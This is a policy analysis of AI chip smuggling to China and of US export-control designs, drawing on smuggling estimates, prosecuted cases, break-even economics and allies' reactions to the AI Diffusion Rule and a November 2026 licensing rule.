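Counts of smuggling cases can badly mislead. In the United States, BIS reports that penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while indictments and arrests rose from 112 to 162. BIS pursued violations harder, and a few large cases can dominate the penalty total, so illegal exports almost certainly did not grow twentyfold as penalties did. A foreign government that improved its policing would also report more cases, and a test that counted them against it would encourage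 it to stop looking for smuggling.

Random checks avoid this problem. Suppose inspectors look for 1,200 chips, chosen at random by serial number, in each of two countries. In the first, 48 chips are missing, or 4%, and the police have reported two smuggling cases. In the second, six are missing, or 0.5%, and the police have reported ten. The second country has five times as many reported cases but appears to have lost a much smaller share of its chips.

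The inspectors should draw the serial numbers from sellers' shipping records, because a data centre's own list would leave out chips that never arrived. If the 1,200 chips were spread over 20 sites in each country, checking the five countries BIS added in November would take 100 visits a year, about 5% of the checks it completed in fiscal 2025. BIS could probably afford that on its current budget, but it would need the sellers' serial numbers and permission to enter the data centres.

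## Which design leaves the least reason to smuggle?

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally start from court cases, news investigations and the grey market inside China. The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers chips that physically entered China and leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

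### Where the 660,000 comes from

Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. First, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China, then lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each handles in a year, with an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips.

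The estimate based on allegations had a median of about 530,000, and the one based on the market model had a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two, giving more weight to the allegations. Some of the same deals appear in both sets of evidence, so the rough agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks.

The weakest assumption is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of diverted chips, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allows for anything from 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%. If the known cases really put 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and less than 190,000 at 80%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up about 90% of the alleged total, and no court has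 established how many of those chips reached China.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a median of about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers simulated shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and front companies that pose as cloud providers and place large orders directly. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI modelled the grey market largely on CNAS's work, so the two results are not independent.

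Shipping records confirm far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 540 H100s at $25,000 each, which is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* documents purchases of at least 56 restricted chips by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and a careful smuggler would not name them, so its totals are surely too low. Smuggling on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips looks likely, but the exact figure is little better than an informed guess.

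### The main cases

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Few of the cases have reached a verdict.

| Case | Route | Licence needed for the transit country then? | Alleged size | Proved by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | United States and Taiwan, then a Southeast Asian company, then China | No, if the company was Thai, as reported | $2.5 billion of purchases | One of three defendants has pleaded guilty |
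| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, then possibly China | No | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Nothing; no US charges announced |
| Aperia | Singapore, then Malaysia, then possibly China | No | $390 million of transactions | Nothing; five people and six companies face charges |
| Hao Global | United States, then Singapore and Hong Kong | No for Singapore; yes for Hong Kong | $160 million exported or attempted | The company and its owner have pleaded guilty |

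Prosecutors say that insiders at the server maker Super Micro had a company in Southeast Asia order servers, then arranged for most of them to be shipped on to China in unmarked boxes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks in April and May 2025, and the group used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the transit company as Thai and the customer as Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers. A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A Super Micro co-founder denies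 the charges, and a third defendant is a fugitive. The company is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting used by Epoch AI. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). Indonesian police searched a subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks but no chips. An anonymous official told The Straits Times that investigators believe much of the hardware went to China (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026).

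Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

Singapore's prosecutors say that the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that it would be the final user of the servers it bought. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The servers then went to Malaysia, and the authorities say only that they may have contained Nvidia chips. Two of the accused companies bought 917 of the servers for more than $100 million, and their next hearing is in January 2027 (Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*).

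The Houston shell company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other men charged in the same investigation deny wrongdoing. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

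### What each design would have stopped

BIS now requires a licence for exports to all the Southeast Asian countries on these routes. If it had done so earlier, a licence officer might have asked how the company in the Super Micro case could use $2.5 billion of servers, since prosecutors say it had no room to store or run that many. But false papers got past the manufacturer's own compliance team, and BIS would have seen much the same papers.

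A cap on quantity limits smuggling even when officials believe the smuggler's lie. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, while the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all unvetted buyers in Thailand together about 50,000 under licence over three years. The scheme would have reached the cap after about a third of its purchases, and other Thai buyers would have had good reason to ask who had used it up.

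Caps are used with fixed country lists only by convention, and a government could just as easily add one to a compliance test or a treaty.

Regular chip counts would have helped most in the Megaspeed case. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who tried to locate ten chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. A simple count of labels would not have caught the replicas in the Super Micro case, so an inspector there would also have needed a way to verify the chips' identity. Grading whole countries would have worked more slowly, because a grade for Singapore or Thailand in early 2024 would have been based on records from before most of the shipments.

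A treaty might have added less, because Singapore and Indonesia cooperated without one. US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025. That was about a year after the investigation opened, but the delay may not have been Singapore's fault. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of holding off on restrictions despite repeated warnings. A treaty could still have given Singapore's prosecutors a more direct charge. The Aperia defendants are charged with lying to suppliers and handling the proceeds, but if Singapore had belonged to a chip treaty, it might also have made the unauthorised re-export itself a crime.

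None of the three designs would have stopped Hao Global from buying its chips. It bought them from Lenovo inside the United States and named an American company as the final user, according to The Wire China. The sale was domestic, so there was no foreign country to list, grade or sign a treaty with. The first load flew from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Hao Global named a Thai buyer for a later order, and BIS agents stopped that shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. Investigators say that other loads left through Canada, which would be in the best tier under almost any scheme.

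BIS broke up the ring after a tip led it to a warehouse in New Jersey. Other schemes also started in the United States. Prosecutors say a fake property company in Florida bought chips for China from September 2023 (US Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*). In October 2026 they arrested the owner of Earthmade, a California computer company, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Singapore (Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)).

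So whatever Washington decides about foreign buyers, it also needs sellers to check American ones. Those checks can work. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a $170 million order for 750 servers that three people allegedly placed in October 2023 on behalf of fake buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, although no licence was needed for Thailand at the time.

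### When smuggling pays

A smuggler who buys a chip, moves it and sells it in China can expect a profit if

(1 − q)r > c + k + qF

Here q is the chance that officials intercept the chip on the way, r is the resale price in China, c is the purchase price, k is the cost of handling and F is the penalty for an intercepted chip. The smuggler pays c and k either way but collects r only if the chip arrives. Rearranging gives the break-even chance of interception:

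q = (r − c − k) / (r + F)

Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so this illustrative example uses r = 1.75c. It assumes that an H100 costs $25,000 and that handling costs a tenth of that, and it leaves out penalties. The chip then sells for $43,750. After $2,500 of handling, the smuggler makes $16,250 if the chip arrives and loses $27,500 if it does not. Smuggling therefore pays unless officials intercept more than about 37% of chips (0.65 divided by 1.75).

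| Resale price | No penalty | Penalty equal to the purchase price | Penalty of twice the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the purchase price | 27% | 16% | 11% |
| 1.75 times | 37% | 24% | 17% |
| 2 times | 45% | 30% | 23% |

Margins vary a lot between deals. Among Epoch AI's cases, one seller sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million, while another sold $180 million of chips for $230 million. The second seller would have lost money on average if officials had intercepted more than about 14% of such shipments.

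Nobody knows the value of q. In the Hao Global case, officials say they kept about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). That is more than 60% of what the company bought or tried to buy, well above the break-even point. But the company had paid only about $53 million, so it lost much less on the rest than the model assumes. Investigators also solved this case, so the average share stopped across all smugglers is surely lower.

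Epoch AI's 25% is the share of diverted chips that are discovered at any time, often long after a customer in China has installed them, so it differs from q. Catching one repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, but the buyers keep those chips and the smuggler may keep the money.

Later detection deters only through the penalty. Suppose officials intercept nothing but eventually trace a quarter of all shipments. With r at 1.75c, the profit on each chip is 0.65c, so the penalty must be at least 2.6 times the purchase price to cancel it out. A fine of twice the purchase price, collected in full every time, would still leave smuggling profitable. In practice, shell companies have few assets to seize, and some organisers live where American courts can't reach them. Prison adds to the deterrent for those who can be arrested, but one conspirator received a sentence of only a year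 and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Better controls can also increase the incentive to smuggle if they make chips scarcer in China, because the resale price rises. Suppose it goes from 1.75 to 2 times the purchase price, while longer routes double the handling cost to 0.2c. The break-even chance of interception then rises from 37% to 40%, so officials have to catch a larger share of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. Legal substitutes for Chinese buyers, such as the H200 sales that BIS began to consider in January 2026 or rented computing power abroad, lower the resale price. Nvidia's refusal to repair diverted chips should also lower it, since it makes the chips less valuable to buyers.

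The formula mostly leaves out the effect of a licence requirement. If BIS or the seller refuses an order, the smuggler has not yet bought anything, so the attempt takes little more than some paperwork. The group behind the failed order of October 2023 allegedly tried again with 500 servers, and that order also fell through. Refusals are valuable because they reduce the number of chips that smugglers obtain, but they do not make smuggling unprofitable for someone who does obtain some.

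To do that, officials have to catch chips in transit, but they don't have to catch 37% at any one point. Suppose US customs stops 10% of smuggled shipments, inspectors in the transit country find 20% of the rest, and that country's border officers stop 15% of what is left. Together they intercept about 39%, compared with 10% without the transit country's help. A design that gives foreign governments no reason to look therefore leaves the smuggler with most of the profit.

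### What sellers and host governments gain

A seller earns the same money from a diverted chip as from an honest sale. Suppose a server builder makes $10 million on a $100 million order. The maximum US fine would be twice the order's value, or $200 million, so knowingly selling to a smuggler would lose money on average if the chance of the full fine were above 5%. But liability depends on knowledge, and a seller who asks few questions may keep the $10 million at much lower risk. The presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 rule weakens that advantage by making some kinds of ignorance costly.

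A company's insiders may also see the bargain differently from its shareholders. Prosecutors say the insiders in the Super Micro case deceived the company's compliance team to drive sales. Shareholders have since sued Super Micro, accusing it of concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

If a bad grade could cut a whole country off from American chips, sellers would care more about that country's record, but each would bear only part of the loss from a downgrade. Suppose a downgrade would cost twenty equal sellers a total of $50 million in profit. The seller that took the suspect order would lose $2.5 million and keep the $10 million it made on that order. A compliance tier for countries therefore does not replace penalties on individual sellers.

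Host governments gain investment, jobs and taxes from imported servers, and they pay to police a law that another country wrote. Suppose better policing costs a government $20 million a year and a higher tier is worth $300 million a year to its economy.

Under a fixed list, policing does not change the country's tier, so the government spends $20 million and gets nothing back from Washington. Under a compliance test, policing that raises the chance of the higher tier by ten percentage points is worth $30 million, which leaves the government $10 million ahead. But if the test also counts smuggling cases against the country, and each case the police announce lowers that chance by one point, the government loses $3 million per case. After four cases, it would have been better off not looking for smuggling. Random checks for missing chips do not discourage policing in this way.

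Singapore charged a fifth person in the Aperia case on 13 November 2026 (CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026)), and three days later BIS announced that chips for Singapore would need a licence. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that Malaysia's police have been investigating alleged diversion since that month, but that the minister in charge would not say whether they had found evidence of it. BIS put Malaysia on the same terms as Singapore. BIS may have had sound reasons for listing both, but the outcome is discouraging because neither government can see any benefit from its police work.

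The exporting country loses useful information when a transit country doesn't report diversions it knows about. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors cite an email in which an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official that 27 servers, bought for about $7.6 million, had all gone to China. If that is true, someone in the transit country's government had a written account of a diversion. Rewarding Malaysia for passing on such information would cost much less than finding it by inspection.

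A treaty gives a host government more to lose from a breach. If a country loses access because its officials let chips through, its banks, hospitals and universities lose it too, and so do the foreign companies that sell to them. Honest buyers then have a reason to report competitors they suspect and to press their government to act. But every country with many chips will have some smuggling, and a government that expects punishment for each case will be tempted to hide the evidence, as it would under a badly designed compliance test. The penalty should therefore be for refusing to inspect, investigate or share evidence, because a government can choose to cooperate but can't promise that nobody will ever smuggle a chip.

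Of the three designs, a compliance test based on missing chips gives host governments the clearest reason to catch smugglers every year. A treaty could add a binding duty to share evidence and make re-export a crime in more places. A fixed list offers neither, but it can cut the supply of chips quickly while a government decides whether to cooperate.

### Does smuggling just move next door?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that listing a country moves smuggling elsewhere. They say that BIS restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in October 2023 partly because of diversion, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. They expected controls there to push it to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. The idea is plausible, because a smuggler needs only a new shell company and freight route, but they give no trade figures to support it.

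The smuggling routes reported since then fit a weaker version of the claim. None of the large cases ran mainly through a country on the October 2023 list. The Super Micro, Megaspeed, Aperia and Earthmade cases all allegedly involved countries for which sellers needed no licence, so smugglers seem to choose the easy route when they can.

That does not show that an existing smuggling trade moved out of the Gulf. An earlier CNAS analysis, from late 2023, judged the volume of smuggled chips to be relatively low, so there may have been little trade to move. Smugglers had also turned to Southeast Asia before the longer list took effect. The three people accused of inventing buyers in Thailand began working together in May 2023 and placed their large order that October.

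The timing is also hard to interpret because in October 2023 BIS tightened the limits on which chips China itself could buy, which raised the demand for smuggled ones. Smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore would probably have grown after that even if BIS had not changed the country list that month.

Vietnam went on the list in October 2023 as a member of group D:1, but the licence requirement did not close the smuggling route through it. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found that a company in Vietnam had sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to Hong Kong in July and October 2024. C4ADS also traced shipments through Vietnam. The known quantities are tiny, though. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found, through three countries, were together worth about half of one percent of the purchases in the Super Micro case.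 A licence requirement may well deter large orders more than small ones, because large orders are harder to explain. The comparison is rough, because trade records and criminal investigations pick up different kinds of smuggler.

Listing a country would still reduce smuggling even if most of the trade moved elsewhere. If a new rule stops 60,000 chips a year and smugglers find other routes for 40,000 of them, China still gets 20,000 fewer. The size of the reduction depends on how many countries remain easy to smuggle through. The AI Diffusion Rule would have left few, because it required a licence or an exception almost everywhere. The Hao Global case suggests, however, that some smugglers would then have bought chips in the United States or shipped them through a close ally. A compliance test that covers every country could detect smuggling that moved to a new one, provided that inspectors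 also sampled chips in countries with good records. Under a treaty, smugglers could still use countries that had not joined, unless members restricted sales to them.

The listing of five more countries in November 2026 gives researchers a second chance to measure displacement. If displacement is strong, chip imports in 2027 should jump in unlisted countries by more than new data centres can explain. Total smuggling will be a poor measure because BIS restricted remote access on the same day, which gives Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad more reason to buy smuggled ones. The share of smuggled chips passing through each country would be a better measure, but calculating it would require serial numbers from seized or resold chips.

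## How does each design treat allies and partners?

In January 2025 Poland had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule was going to cap its purchases at about 50,000 over three years. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, expected only minor short-term effects in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). Polish politicians protested anyway, because Washington had put France and Germany in the top tier and left Poland out.

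### Protests against the AI Diffusion Rule

President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had ended up in "the second basket of countries" (translated by Small Wars Journal, 2025). The Polish embassy asked Washington for its reasons, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. A deputy prime minister also raised the matter with US Vice President JD Vance in Paris (Erling, Reuters). Deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski said that Poland would use less than 10% of its limit that year. He worried more about the long term, because he thought Washington's decisions were arbitrary and so hard to plan around (CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning*, 2025).

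The EU planned several "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* warned that the national cap could jeopardise a Portuguese bid for one. If the processors were Nvidia B200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 227,000 H100s, or 4.5 times the cap. A Portuguese company with validated status could have bought that many by the end of 2026, but a European project would then have depended on Washington's approval.

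The rule put 10 EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. Members of the European Parliament argued in *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) that this threatened the single market, in which companies are supposed to operate on equal terms across the union. In *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, Hmaidi and Chang of the think tank MERICS give the example of a cloud company with customers in Austria that might put its data centre in Germany, where it would not need a permit.

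A German or French company could have used the top-tier exception, but an Austrian company would have faced the middle-tier limits even in Germany, because the exception depended on the parent company's nationality. The rule would therefore have treated companies operating in the same country differently, as well as treating countries differently.

European Commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič said in their *Joint Statement* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected to the unequal treatment of NATO allies.

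India, Israel and Switzerland were also outside the top tier. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, called the decision "difficult to understand" and said it could hurt the United States, since Swiss researchers use the chips for work that benefits Americans (blue News (2025)). Switzerland hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, according to Swissinfo. A source in the Israeli market called the limits "a major blow" (Shilov, *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license*). Globes expected Nvidia's Israeli operation to get an exemption quickly (*How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*).

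When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (The Portugal News (2025)). The new administration had a political reason to criticise the old one, but the protests support the statement. The caps never took effect, so their impact on investment is unknown.

### Singapore's reply in November 2026

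The day after BIS announced the new licence requirement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. According to figures from 2025 in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. The government had explained the gap in February 2025 by pointing out that global companies often have their bills sent to a regional office (CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*).

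The figures largely rule out the suspicion that a fifth of Nvidia's chips disappear into Singapore. But Nvidia's data-centre sales were around $50 billion a quarter in late 2025, and even 1% of that would buy about 20,000 H100s. A middleman can also arrange a diversion in a billing centre even if the servers never pass through it. A licence requirement based on destination won't cover an order that a company in Singapore pays for and sends straight to an unlisted country.

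Wong said that Singapore tracks how its data centres use their chips, and offered to help US officials check this. The next day Singapore announced that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, had spoken to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", and BIS planned briefings for industry (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Neither side announced an exemption or a test that Singapore could pass to get one.

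Singapore's home affairs ministry also says that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests (The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo said that the server maker Super Micro had given investigators very little information either, though she acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding it (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

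On 27 November Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore was reviewing its own rules and monitoring, but that its police could not investigate abroad and needed evidence from other countries (The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026)). If BIS grades Singapore on prosecutions while American agencies hold the evidence, the grade will partly depend on how much of it they share. A fair test would count only leads that came with enough evidence to act on.

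### Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Malaysia tightened its own rules well before BIS listed it. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. An investment bank quoted in The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* hoped that this would placate Washington. The permit rule gives Malaysia much of the law it would need to control re-exports, but doesn't guarantee that the controls will work.

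Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the November rule and promised to inform all 117 approved projects (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The government also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import, and the digital ministry expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The trade ministry does not currently have details of the centres' Chinese customers because operators never had to report them and most have signed confidentiality agreements, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

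Johari also wants US officials to vet buyers and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips, so that his officials can monitor them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). This would take BIS little work, since the new licence applications will contain the companies' names.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was "prepared" for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

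Brazil set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule was a licence requirement, not a ban. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the US listed Brazil because its data centre industry was growing fast and Huawei runs cloud services there. The US did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Officials have not ruled out contesting the rule, but they showed little alarm and recognised how much the US controls supply (Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*).

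### Israeli designers and Israeli buyers

The November rule treats Israeli chip designers worse than Israeli chip buyers. Designers based in Israel cannot be "authorized", so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved individually. In April, BIS had given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval (BIS 2026), so a company planning to apply in December may still have lacked approval in November.

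The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC works with Israeli start-ups including NextSilicon, NeuReality and Hailo, according to Globes' *הישראלית שמונתה במהלך המלחמה לבכירה במפעל השבבים הטייוואני*. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese and some non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The report does not name the designers, so it is unclear whether any were Israeli.

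Buyers in Israel are doing much better. On 30 November Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its newest chips there by 2030. A week earlier Washington had approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, of which up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres (The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026)). An ally's treatment can therefore depend on which part of the industry a rule covers, as well as on how much Washington trusts its government.

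### The designs on four counts

| | Fixed country list | Compliance-based access | Treaty-based access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability for investors** | Good until the list changes | Good only with a published standard and deadlines for decisions | Good if the terms bind both sides for a fixed period |
| **Perceived fairness** | Poor among allies left off without a stated reason | Better, if every country faces the same test | Good among equals, poor if large buyers get special terms |
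| **Burden on small states** | Very light | Heavy, because they need laws, inspectors and records | Heavy, though members can agree to pay for help |
| **Pressure to choose between the United States and China** | High when a country's ties to China put it on the list | Lower, if the test covers only chips and computing power | Highest, because the government takes a public position |

Investors in Southeast Asia can't predict how long licences will take. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies: "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits." He expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. If chips arrived six months late, a company that had borrowed $500 million at 8% a year to build a data centre would pay $20 million in interest before it had anything to rent out, even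 if BIS eventually approved the licence.

The only published estimate of the cost to a whole economy is modest. The bank CIMB calculates that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027 in a worst case. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centres and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia's economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. There are early signs of disruption: Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and the credit rating agency Fitch expects data centre investment across Asia-Pacific to slow (The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026)).

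A compliance test could reduce this uncertainty by setting a deadline. If BIS had to decide within 60 days for countries that passed, a lender could at least put a date in the contract. A list can be as predictable while it lasts, but Standerski's complaint shows that even a generous cap worries investors if nobody knows why a country got it.

Partners have made two complaints about fairness. Poland and Switzerland wanted to know why they ranked below similar countries, and a published test would show them. Brazil's software association, ABES, objects that American subsidiaries are exempt from the licence requirement while their Brazilian competitors have to wait. A better test for countries would not fix that unless BIS also let Brazilian companies qualify for the exemption.

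A country can fail a fair compliance test because it lacks the officials to pass it. When Washington asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister at the time said that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not" (Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025)). Malaysia at least has a strategic trade law. An economist quoted by CNA said that Thailand has not fully implemented its own framework and that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws.

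Inspections may not need many staff. If three officials spent three days at each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects twice a year, that would take about 2,100 working days, or roughly ten full-time staff. People who can trace a shell company's owners or tell an H100 from a replica are harder to find, and even a country with only five data centres needs them. BIS could lend experts, or neighbouring countries could share a team. BIS could also grade a new system on its progress for the first few years, provided that a large leak still led to limits on new orders.

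Southeast Asian governments have courted data centre investment from both the United States and China. Under the US rule, a data centre can serve Chinese companies below the threshold, host their recommender systems or apply for a licence. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* quotes Greg Poling of CSIS, who sums up Washington's message more strictly as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". An operator that fears losing its next chip order may well turn Chinese customers away to be safe.

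China could punish companies for carrying out US chip restrictions. Okun and Viterale note that in May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies enforcing US restrictions on Huawei chips could break China's law against foreign sanctions. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised to take the necessary measures, without specifying them (Veja's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos*).

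A narrow compliance test leaves a partner the most freedom to avoid taking sides, because its government can say that it is policing smugglers rather than joining a bloc. The partner loses much of that freedom if Huawei's presence counts against it, as it apparently did for Brazil. Brazil would then have to push out a Chinese company to improve its standing, even if none of its American chips went missing. That could be costly, because China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009 (Antonelli 2026, in *Entre Washington e Pequim*).

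### Would excluded buyers turn to Huawei?

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule warned that it would drive buyers to Chinese chips. One critic, quoted by Globes, said the United States was probably "handing most of the global AI and GPU market" to Chinese competitors. The usual reply is that China has too few chips to sell. Hmaidi and Chang wrote in February 2025 that other countries would have to follow American rules until someone else could supply high-end chips.

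Reliable figures for Huawei's exports of AI chips are scarce, so the best evidence is how many chips China can make. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could make under half a million H200-class chips in 2026, well below what Nvidia shipped in a single quarter of 2024. Chinese buyers have also been paying up to twice the maker's price for smuggled Nvidia chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese factories had plenty to spare.

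Supply may have tightened since November. TSMC has told staff to halt orders from Chinese designers that use its 16-nanometre or more advanced processes, unless the customer has a US licence (The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*). Some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then. Their customers may now compete for Huawei's chips, which would leave fewer for export.

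The reply is less convincing for small buyers. Poland's stock of 5,000 chips is about 1% of half a million, so Beijing could supply a buyer that small if it wanted the political benefit, though it could not easily replace the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported. A supplier could also serve several countries from the same chips by offering access to its cloud, as Huawei does in Brazil.

So American companies are unlikely to lose much of the world market through exclusion in the next year or two, but they could lose a few countries. The larger risk comes later, because a government that has been cut off has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier available, and Chinese designers will have foreign customers waiting when their output grows.

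### The allies that make chipmaking tools

How soon that happens depends partly on the countries that supply chipmaking machines. If the Dutch government relaxed its controls on ASML's lithography machines because Washington had insulted it, China could make more chips. If China's output rose by a fifth, from 500,000 H200-class chips a year to 600,000, the extra 100,000 would be about twice as many as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let unvetted Polish buyers import under licence in three years.

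BIS partly avoided this risk in 2025, deliberately or not, because the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan were all in the top tier. Poland and Portugal, which were not, had less to retaliate with. The European Commission took their side, but it cannot relax Dutch controls for them. In April 2025 the Commission tried to coordinate national control lists through a non-binding recommendation (Baker McKenzie).

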